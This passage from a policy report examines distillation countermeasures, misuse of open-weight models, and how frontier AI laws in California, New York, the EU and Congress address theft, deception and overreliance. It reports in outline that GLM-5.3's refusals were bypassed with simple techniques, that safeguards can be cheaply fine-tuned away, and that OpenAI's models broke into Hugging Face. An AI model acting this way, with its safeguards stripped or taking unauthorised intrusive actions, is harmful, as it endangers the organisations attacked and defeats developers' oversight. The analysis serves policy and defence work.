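Honest customers won't notice that their answers are worse either. In the example above, this would affect 24,875 of them. A customer who loses an account can complain or go to a competitor, but one who receives a slightly wrong dosage calculation or subtly faulty code may use it, since people accept most of a model's wrong answers even when nobody has made them harder to spot. The Next Web raised this objection the day after the advisory came out. It reported that the agencies suggest informing legitimate researchers, but a provider that could reliably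 identify legitimate users would not have flagged them.

Copiers are also better able than ordinary customers to notice altered answers. The agencies report that the Chinese companies use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect such countermeasures. If a company passes its customers' requests to Claude, as Moonshot did, the altered answers would reach people who have never heard of the dispute.

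Anthropic wrote in February that it was developing safeguards to make answers less useful for copying "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". The measures it described in September were summaries, blocks and bans, and none involved secretly giving worse answers. Openly blocking a suspicious request seems better than secretly giving a worse answer, at least until false alarms are very rare, because a legitimate customer who is blocked by mistake knows to look elsewhere.

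Watermarking also alters an answer, but it need not make the answer worse. In 2024 Tom Sander and colleagues showed that a model trained on watermarked text picks up traces of the watermark, which a test can detect in the model's own writing. Watermarking would not prevent copying, but it could provide the evidence that the Chinese ministry says is missing.

Strong safeguards on one model may also lead copiers to switch to another. Z.AI tried to copy Fable's hacking skills but gave up because of Anthropic's restrictions on that subject. Its employees then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. A provider that protects only its newest model therefore leaves copiers an older one that is still fairly good to learn from.

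## Misuse of weights outside the developer's control

A developer that catches someone copying its model through the API can close the account. It loses that option once other people hold the weights, whether a thief took them, an early user leaked them or the developer published them.

### What the developer can no longer do

According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up the ability to detect misuse, improve safeguards as people find weaknesses, choose who has access and withdraw the model. The developer can publish a repaired version, but nobody has to install it, and the faulty one keeps working.

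Hardware is not much of an obstacle to running published weights. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026, has 320 billion weights and a licence that lets anyone use and alter them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At eight bits each, the weights fit in the memory of two 192-gigabyte AI chips. Before publishing them, Z.ai acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people changed or used them (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)).

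A model's trained refusal of harmful requests is stored in its weights, unlike external filters, but anyone who can alter the weights can remove it, often easily. The two House committee chairs who reported on Chinese open models in November 2026 put the cost of removal at a few thousand dollars of computing.

Attackers may not need to alter the model. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a known software flaw. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64–100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai.

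A company that hosts an open-weight model can monitor its customers and ban them. No hosting company has that control when users run the model on their own servers, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2 and as a criminal can.

### What investigators have recorded

In late September and early October 2026, intruders broke into at least seven South Korean financial institutions and exposed the data of at least 68,000 people (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). Shinhan Bank counted about 25,000 affected customers, KB Kookmin Bank 119 and Hana Bank 89. Investigators found traces of Artex, a tool that uses AI to look for weaknesses and plan attacks, but a week after the first reports they had not identified the attacker (Lee, 2026, *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*).

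The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites public reports that a DeepSeek model powered the tool. DeepSeek could have closed the attacker's account if the attacker used its API, but it could not have intervened if the attacker ran a private copy of the model.

Someone can sometimes still control access to an open-weight model used in malware. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described LameHug, a malicious program that used Qwen, an open-weight model made by Alibaba, to generate its commands. The program reached Qwen through Hugging Face's API, so Hugging Face could have cut it off even though Alibaba couldn't. A month later the security company ESET announced the first AI-powered ransomware, which used an open-weight OpenAI model and turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University.

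Criminals use both hosted and open-weight models for fraud. In June 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two versions of WormGPT, a name sellers use for chatbots that will write phishing emails. One ran on xAI's Grok through its API and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. xAI could shut down the first by closing the seller's account, but Mistral could not do this to a seller who runs a private copy of Mixtral.

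Image and video models matter most for sexual imagery. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, found 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. Its analysts believed that offenders had adapted freely available models. But the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok, a hosted model, made about three million sexualised images in eleven days around New Year 2026, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI then restricted the feature, but no one can impose such a restriction on copies of a model whose weights have been published.

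Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November 2025 it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 targets. Anthropic closed the accounts in both cases, but only after the attacks had begun. A developer that controls access to its model therefore seems better able to end misuse than to prevent it.

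These cases can't show whether criminals misuse privately run models more than models accessed through an API. Anthropic finds misuse of Claude in its own records, whereas investigators learn about misuse of a privately run model only if it leaves traces or they seize the computer. There will therefore be more reports of API misuse even if both kinds of misuse are equally common.

### Marginal risk

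Someone who misuses a model might have done the same harm without it. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that the debate over open models should therefore concern marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the weights − expected harm without them

The second term includes everything else a bad actor could use, such as search engines, textbooks, hired experts and other models. Kapoor and his co-authors found that most research on misuse had not made this comparison.

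Suppose 1,000 people each try to break into a company. Ten succeed with search engines alone, 30 with the best free model, and 45 with a newly published model. The new model's marginal risk is 15 break-ins, the increase over the best free model, rather than the increase of 35 over search engines or the total of 45.

If ten thieves instead keep the new model to themselves, the same odds give an average of 0.15 extra break-ins. But people who can steal a frontier model are probably much more capable than the average attacker, and may plan something worse than breaking into one company. Defenders also don't get access to the model after a secret theft, as they would after a public release.

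Amodei made part of this comparison at the Senate hearing in July 2023, when he compared AI tools with search engines and books. Hendrix records him saying that some steps in making biological weapons require knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks, and that AI tools could already fill in some of it, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". Judging the theft of a particular model would also require comparing it with the other models available.

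Software makers often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Skilled hackers could already do this kind of work, so the result doesn't by itself establish the marginal risk, which depends on how many more people can now do it and how much cheaper it has become.

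Stealing or publishing weights that are no better than a free model's adds almost no risk, because anyone could already download the free model. This holds only if the two models are equally good at the dangerous task, and models with similar average scores can differ on it. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 resembled a closed model from December 2025 overall, but one from February 2026 at hacking.

Applying the test to one release at a time can also miss the total harm, because each new open model becomes part of what is already available. If ten releases in a row each enable three more break-ins, each may look acceptable, yet together they enable 30. A government that cares about the total has to compare each model with a fixed starting point as well as with the previous model.

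The marginal risk from theft of an unreleased frontier model can be large. In July 2026 CAISI published scores on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in building attacks on a browser component. GLM-5.2, probably the best open model at the time, scored 21.4%, and Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. CAISI tested Mythos Preview with its external filters switched off, roughly as a thief would get it.

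That advantage did not last long. By late September, Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was good at building complete attacks without human help. Anthropic had meanwhile let selected defenders use Mythos Preview, and they had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. An early theft would have taken away much of their head start. If a thief takes a model two months before its release, and open models catch up six months after the release, the thief has an eight-month advantage.

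Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers can now run long hacking tasks on near-frontier open models without anyone watching, while most defenders can't use Mythos. He expects criminals to start selling access to such models, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords. A slightly weaker model with no monitoring may well be more useful to a criminal than a better one that reports suspicious use, so comparing only test scores underestimates the marginal risk of publishing weights.

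### How far open models trail the frontier

A stolen frontier model remains unusually dangerous until open models catch up with it. Researchers estimate this lag by finding the earlier closed model that an open model matches.

| Source | Skill | Open models tested | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Overall | To October 2025 | About 3 |
| Epoch AI | Overall | January–May 2026 | 4 on average |
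| CAISI | Overall | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 |
| AISI | Hacking | January–September 2025 | 6–10 |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4–7 |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 4 |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3, 2026 | 6–7 |

How far open models appear to lag depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* gives a lag of 4–6 months on public tests and 8–10 months on private ones. Developers can train towards public tests, deliberately or not, so the private figure may be the better guide. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test.

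The House committee chairs concluded that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in critical areas, particularly hacking. Their main evidence is that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview, then five months old, at building attacks. Epoch AI estimates that the same model lags by 6–7 months in hacking more broadly. Both estimates can be right because the lag differs between skills, and a bank planning its defences should prepare for the shorter one. In simulations by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model but still behind the leaders (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)).

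### Safeguards that survive alteration

If a model's safeguards could survive retraining, developers could publish its weights with much less risk. One approach is to simulate an attacker's retraining during training and adjust the weights until the model's refusals survive it. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes a stronger version of this method.

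So far such defences have not held up well. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) explains why they erode as an attacker continues training, and *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) also finds them vulnerable. The defences are also hard to compare, because researchers have tested them against different attacks and measured success differently. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to fix that by testing 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against the same nine kinds of tampering.

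Someone who holds a model's weights can repeatedly try to remove its safeguards without anyone knowing, whereas each failed attack on a hosted model risks a ban. A defence can still be worthwhile if it makes removing the safeguards expensive. Raising the cost from a few thousand dollars to a million would stop most fraudsters, though not an intelligence agency.

Developers can also keep dangerous knowledge out of the training text, which leaves less for an attacker to unlock. In August 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, including researchers at AISI, removed text about dangerous biology before training models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtering did little harm to the models' other abilities, and the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such text. But they could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in the prompt, and far larger models might work out more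 of the missing knowledge on their own. Filtering suits biology better than hacking, because the knowledge needed to attack software overlaps heavily with ordinary programming.

### For and against open weights

Open weights have benefits that an API can't fully match. A hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patient records to the developer, adapt it to its own work, and keep using the same version even if the developer changes or retires it. AISI warns about the risks of open weights but also says that some of its own safety research requires access to weights.

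Open models also push prices down, which benefits attackers as well as other users. AISI estimated that one long hacking test cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far as the other two.

Supporters of open weights also argue that they help defenders. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the safeguards on leading American models stopped them from helping with the investigation, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, replies in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Both arguments are plausible, and whether attackers or defenders benefit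 more probably depends on how much warning defenders get. Z.ai gave selected security partners two weeks with GLM-5.3 before it published the weights, which is very little time for a hospital to update its systems.

On 20 November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China, published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open models. Their examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, maker of the coding tool Cursor. The companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). The chairs had acknowledged in a July letter that the models offer competitive ability, lower cost and more room to customise (quoted in House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate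 DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, 2026).

The chairs compare the models to network equipment from Huawei, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace such equipment. The chairs argue that models could be harder to remove because a company can download one, alter it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. They also warn that a model's behaviour may differ in ways that ordinary tests miss.

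The comparison is weaker on dependence. The chairs fear that Chinese developers will attract users with low prices and then tighten their terms, and they cite new licences that require some large companies to negotiate separately. But a developer can't recall a released model from companies such as DoorDash, just as it can't recall one from criminals. A company that already holds GLM-5.3 under its present licence can keep using it, although it might have to pay for the next version or do without it. On security, CAISI found that publicly known attacks never made GLM-5.2 act for an outsider, but that it was more vulnerable to CAISI's own attacks than the American models were.

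The chairs recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building competitive American open models. A bill that Congress advanced in September would also promote American open models (The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026)). Good American models could reduce companies' dependence on Chinese developers, but criminals could download them just as easily.

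## How frontier AI regulation treats the three risks

Frontier AI regulation applies to the developers of the most capable models. Legislators have mostly written these rules to prevent catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and have given less attention to harms such as a customer mistaking a chatbot for a person or a patient following bad advice.

### Four designs

At the May 2023 hearing, Altman suggested requiring a licence to develop and release models "above a threshold of capabilities". According to Hendrix's transcript, he later said that computing power would be the easiest threshold to apply, though it would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He would have preferred to define the capabilities themselves, such as the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or to help create new biological agents.

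Montgomery asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Under IBM's plan, the strictest rules would apply to the uses that could hurt people most, and companies would have to assess the impact of those uses. This approach suits overreliance, because a wrong answer about a drug dose does more harm than one about a film. It does little about theft, because a thief won't follow rules on how AI may be used.

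Both plans had commercial advantages for the companies that proposed them. OpenAI could afford to apply for a licence more easily than a new competitor could. Rules on how models are used shift some of the burden from a model's developer to the companies that apply it.

Senators Blumenthal and Hawley combined the two approaches in a one-page framework, which Blumenthal's office published in September 2023. An independent body would license both sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. People would have a right to know when they were dealing with an AI, and developers would have to disclose how accurate their models were. Victims could sue, and export controls would limit the transfer of advanced models to China and Russia.

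The framework therefore covered the first two risks quite well. It was weaker on theft, because export controls stop a company from selling a model abroad but don't require it to protect the model's weights. The licence conditions included testing and incident reports but not the security of weights. Congress never enacted the framework.

Toner's proposal in 2026 was more modest. She called transparency duties a "minimal, light-touch approach" that experts with very different political views support. She wanted companies to disclose test results, safety arguments and how far they had automated their own AI research. She also wanted protection for employees who report dangers, because existing whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal conduct, and a dangerous practice at an AI company may be legal.

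A licensing body can stop a release, but it has to decide in advance what is safe enough. A transparency law can only make sure that people know about the risks. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for starting with mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The American states have so far chosen transparency too.

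### What the frontier laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) was the first state law specifically on frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Newsom called it a blueprint for other states. The law has been in force since January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had over $500 million in revenue the previous year.

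These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

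The framework must describe how the developer protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders and outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer that promised only basic security and delivered it would comply with this part, although the promise would be public and might embarrass the developer.

California's SB 53 counts the theft of a frontier model's weights as a "critical safety incident", which the company must report, only if it results in death or bodily injury. Suppose a criminal group copies the weights from a San Francisco company in March and nobody is hurt. The company doesn't have to report the theft as a critical safety incident. If someone uses the stolen model to attack a hospital in September and a patient dies, the company has 15 days from discovering the incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services.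 By then the government has lost six months in which it could have warned hospitals, and the company may never learn which model the attackers used. Other laws may require earlier disclosure. For example, companies listed on an American stock exchange generally have to tell investors about a material cyberattack within four business days of judging it material.

New York's RAISE Act is not yet in force. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026. She had objected that the original imposed broad duties without enough detail, and the amendments bring the law close to California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The text published by the New York State Senate introduces the duty to publish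 a framework in the same words as California's law. New York goes further on supervision by giving its Department of Financial Services power to write rules and creating an office there to apply them. Illinois has also enacted a frontier law.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 requires providers of such models to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intrusion. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which is separate from the code on marking AI content. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, but the Act still applies to it.

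Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must specify which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days, even if no one has been hurt.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU rules for models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
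| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

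The New York deadlines come from PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* and the penalties from BillTrack50, both of which summarise the amending bill. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum European fine is €600 million. A $1 million fine under an American state law is less than half an hour of that company's revenue, so the state laws probably depend more on publicity than on fines.

California's SB 53 and the EU code both consider marginal risk, but they use different baselines. SB 53 disregards harmful information that people can already get in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model", such as a textbook. A developer therefore can't excuse its model by pointing to an open-weight model that gives the same answers. The EU code exempts a model from the security commitment if at least one model that anyone can download is more capable. That test could exempt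 a model that is weaker overall but better at hacking.

### Why a computing threshold suits theft

A common approximation for the computing needed to train a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights used for each token and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of 6 comes from about two operations per weight to process a token and four to work out how to adjust the weights. A model that uses 500 billion weights per token and trains on 40 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which puts it just above California's threshold.

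The amount of computing used to train a model partly indicates how attractive it is to a thief, because stealing a model mainly saves the cost of training one, and models trained with more computing tend to be more capable. A developer also knows roughly how much computing a model will need before training starts, so it can protect the weights from the beginning. Only a few companies train the largest models, and each controls its own models' weights.

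The threshold is much less informative about deception. By Russell's figures, the ChatGPT of 2023 had 175 billion weights, and if it trained on 300 billion tokens, it needed about 3 × 10²³ operations. That is less than 1/300 of California's threshold, yet ChatGPT could already write like a person. In the Turing tests, changing GPT-4.5's instructions doubled the share of games it won, without any new training. The retailer that names its bot "Emma" decides how human it seems, but may never have trained a model.

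Overreliance also depends on factors after training, such as whether the user is under time pressure or whether the chatbot links to its sources. Models trained with less computing power are often less accurate, so a rule that covered only the largest models could exclude those that make the most mistakes. However, people use the largest models more and may check their answers less.

Even for theft, the threshold has gaps. A start-up with $50 million in revenue could train a model above 10²⁶ operations with investors' money. It would have to publish a short report on the model but not a framework describing its security, even though its weights, if stolen, might be just as dangerous as a larger company's.

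Distillation can also produce a capable model with less computing. The EU tries to account for this by counting the computing used to generate synthetic training data, but it leaves out the computing used to train the model that generated the data. Generating text takes only about two operations per weight for each token. If a copier collects 16 billion tokens from a model that uses 500 billion weights per token, generating them adds 1.6 × 10²² operations to the count, less than 0.2% of the European threshold.

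California has partly anticipated these problems. In SB 53, the legislature acknowledges that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and the law requires the state's technology department to recommend each year whether to update the definitions. A better definition could improve the rules on theft, but no computing threshold would show whether a customer thinks Emma is human.

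### Which law reaches which risk

Frontier AI rules generally cover the theft of weights directly, leave chatbot disclosure to consumer law, and leave overreliance mostly to lawsuits, though there are some important exceptions.

| Law | Not knowing it is a machine | Accepting wrong answers | Theft of weights | Copying through answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | Only if part of a catastrophe | Security plan, but a report only after death or injury | No |
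| New York RAISE Act (2027) | No | Much as in California | Framework duty like California's | No |
| EU rules for models with systemic risk | Only large-scale manipulation | Hallucination is one factor in assessing risk | Security duty and reports of theft | No specific duty |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Yes | Indirectly | No | No |
| EU rules for high-risk uses (from December 2027) | Partly | Yes, through human oversight | Only general system security | No |
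| US state chatbot laws | Yes, in some conversations | Mostly no | No | No |
| Consumer protection and liability law | Yes, if it misleads people | Yes, usually after harm | Only indirectly | No |
| Hacking and trade-secret laws | No | No | Yes, against the thief | Uncertain |

The American frontier laws are weaker on theft than one might expect. SB 53 requires a company to explain how it protects its model weights but sets no standard for that protection. Neither state's law punishes the thief, so prosecutors rely on older laws, such as those they used against Linwei Ding. SB 53's security provisions don't apply when a customer copies a model using its answers, because the customer never accesses the weights.

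SB 53 and the EU code both address some forms of deception. SB 53's list of crimes includes theft by false pretences, so it could cover a model that, without human oversight, poses as a human to swindle people, but only if a single incident caused more than $1 billion in damage. The EU code lists harmful manipulation of large populations among the systemic risks. Neither would cover a small shop's undisclosed chatbot, but the chatbot notice laws are meant for such cases.

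The main exception on overreliance is Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, including some used in hiring, education and medical devices. It requires providers to design these systems so that the people who supervise them can stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on their output. This is close to what Montgomery asked for, because the duty depends on the use and covers small models as well. The duty doesn't apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

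Requiring only awareness may also be too weak, since people who know that a model can be wrong still accept many of its wrong answers. A hospital could comply by teaching its doctors about automation bias and still give them no time to check the model's answers.

### Congress and the states

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, but it has repeatedly considered overriding the states' laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order can't repeal them.

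The main proposals in 2026 have become stricter on developers and more generous to the states:

| Proposal | Main power over developers | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, House draft, June | A framework that one safety group considered too weak | Three-year preemption |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Independent audits, incident reports and emergency powers | Preemption of three specific functions |
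| Senate draft, September | Duty of care and power to block unsafe models | Preemption |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Stronger state laws remain |
| SAFE AI Act, outline in November | Government tests, safety standards and power to block models | Stronger state laws remain |
| MONITOR Act, December | Approval required before release | Stronger state laws remain |

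*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes the June draft, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the September one. The last three rows are based on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), which calls the disappearance of preemption from all three bills a remarkable political shift.

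Even the earlier House drafts would have left state chatbot laws largely alone. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that the drafts limited state regulation of model development but let states keep regulating deployment. Protecting model weights from theft is mostly a matter of development, while chatbot notices and bad advice arise in deployment. A preemption law that drew the same line would make Congress responsible for theft and leave the other two risks to the states.

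On theft, the July FRONTIER bill would close the gap in California's law. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) classifies unauthorised access to model weights, or their exfiltration, as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. According to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), a separate bill on copying would let AI companies share more information about distillation and other security threats, whereas their lawyers now advise them to limit such sharing.

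Proposals for licensing have also returned. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, much as Altman suggested in 2023. The Ban Superintelligence Act would require a permit even to work on advanced AI. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would decide what counts as advanced and have complete access to companies' data centres. The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years. The bill's main supporters are Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and it is unclear whether more moderate Democrats will back it.

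The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three main bills with sponsors from both parties. Its sponsors call it "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before they were used internally or released. Developers would be liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. This could help a company whose systems an AI agent had broken into, but it is less clear that it would help a user who followed a model's bad medical advice. Most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim considers its biggest problem.

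The government already influences releases without a licensing law. Shortly before the June draft, Trump signed an executive order to set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models, according to ArcaMax. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that this is licensing in practice.

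A company can in theory refuse a voluntary request, but it may not feel free to if it needs the government's goodwill. A statute could at least set criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. However, a formal licence might be harder to remove than a voluntary arrangement if it turned out to protect the largest developers from competition.

### Enforcement through older law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate a chatbot without a new AI law because its founding statute prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. That can cover a bot that poses as a human salesperson or a company that exaggerates how accurate its model is.

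In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency also wanted testimony from Anthropic's executives and had sent similar demands to people at other companies. Anthropic said the inquiry could be costly and lead to changes in how it designs its models. The FTC has not established that either company broke the law.

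An earlier case shows how this power can apply to overreliance. DoNotPay sold a subscription to what it called a robot lawyer. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the product's work was as good as a human lawyer's. In a settlement that became final in February 2025, DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and warn past subscribers about the product's limits. The violation was the claim about quality, so the FTC didn't have to find a customer who had lost a case because of a wrong answer. But it generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice unless the company has also broken a more specific rule or an earlier order.

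State attorneys general can enforce similar laws, often with stronger penalties. Eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped or failed to discourage people considering suicide or violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

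These suits concern OpenAI's public statements as well as ChatGPT's answers to users. This may make them easier to win than a claim that a particular answer was negligent. A company could also reduce its legal risk by promising less, without changing the model. A prominent disclaimer might protect the company more than its users, who often ignore such warnings.

People who are harmed can also sue. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 after its website chatbot wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's information. The tribunal saw no reason why the passenger should have checked one part of the website against another. The ruling puts the cost of the error on the company, which chose to use the chatbot and could have tested it.

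Suing a developer has been harder. The American radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT gave a journalist a false report that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. It noted that OpenAI had warned about errors, and that the journalist had not believed the claim and soon established that it was false. The journalist's checking prevented the harm, so Walters had little to sue over. The result might have been different if the journalist had published the accusation.

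Liability works best when one person suffers a large loss and can trace it to a chatbot's answer. A voter who stays at home because a chatbot gave the wrong date has lost something important, but it is hard to put a monetary value on that loss and even harder to recover enough to pay a lawyer. If a million people each lose ten minutes to a wrong answer, nobody will sue, although together they have lost about 19 years. Public enforcers can add up small harms like these, which is one reason to have consumer law as well as lawsuits.

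Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft from October 2026 that would help people sue AI developers for damages. On the same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic risks.

### Does catastrophe crowd out present harm?

Some critics fear that talk of catastrophe takes attention from the harms AI is already doing. If politicians can discuss only so many risks, a hearing about engineered viruses takes the place of one about wrong medical advice. Companies might even prefer that politicians focus on distant dangers, because rules about those dangers cost them less today.

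Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025), of the University of Zurich, tested part of this idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, people read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. In every case, participants cared much more about the immediate harms.

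The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that one fear replaces another in people's minds. But while a person can worry about two things at once, legislatures have limited time and regulators have limited budgets, so work on one risk could still displace work on another. Reading a headline once is also a weak test of what years of news coverage might do.

State legislatures' records give little support to the complaint. Newsom signed SB 53 and the companion chatbot law within about two weeks of each other in 2025. In 2026 states considered nearly 126 chatbot bills, while AEI counts only three states with frontier laws. Congress has enacted nothing on frontier models, but in April 2025 it passed a law against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones.

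The EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses, which address overreliance, but kept its rules for models with systemic risk on schedule. This doesn't establish that concern about catastrophe displaced attention to present harms, because companies had complained about the cost of the high-risk rules and the technical standards they needed were late.

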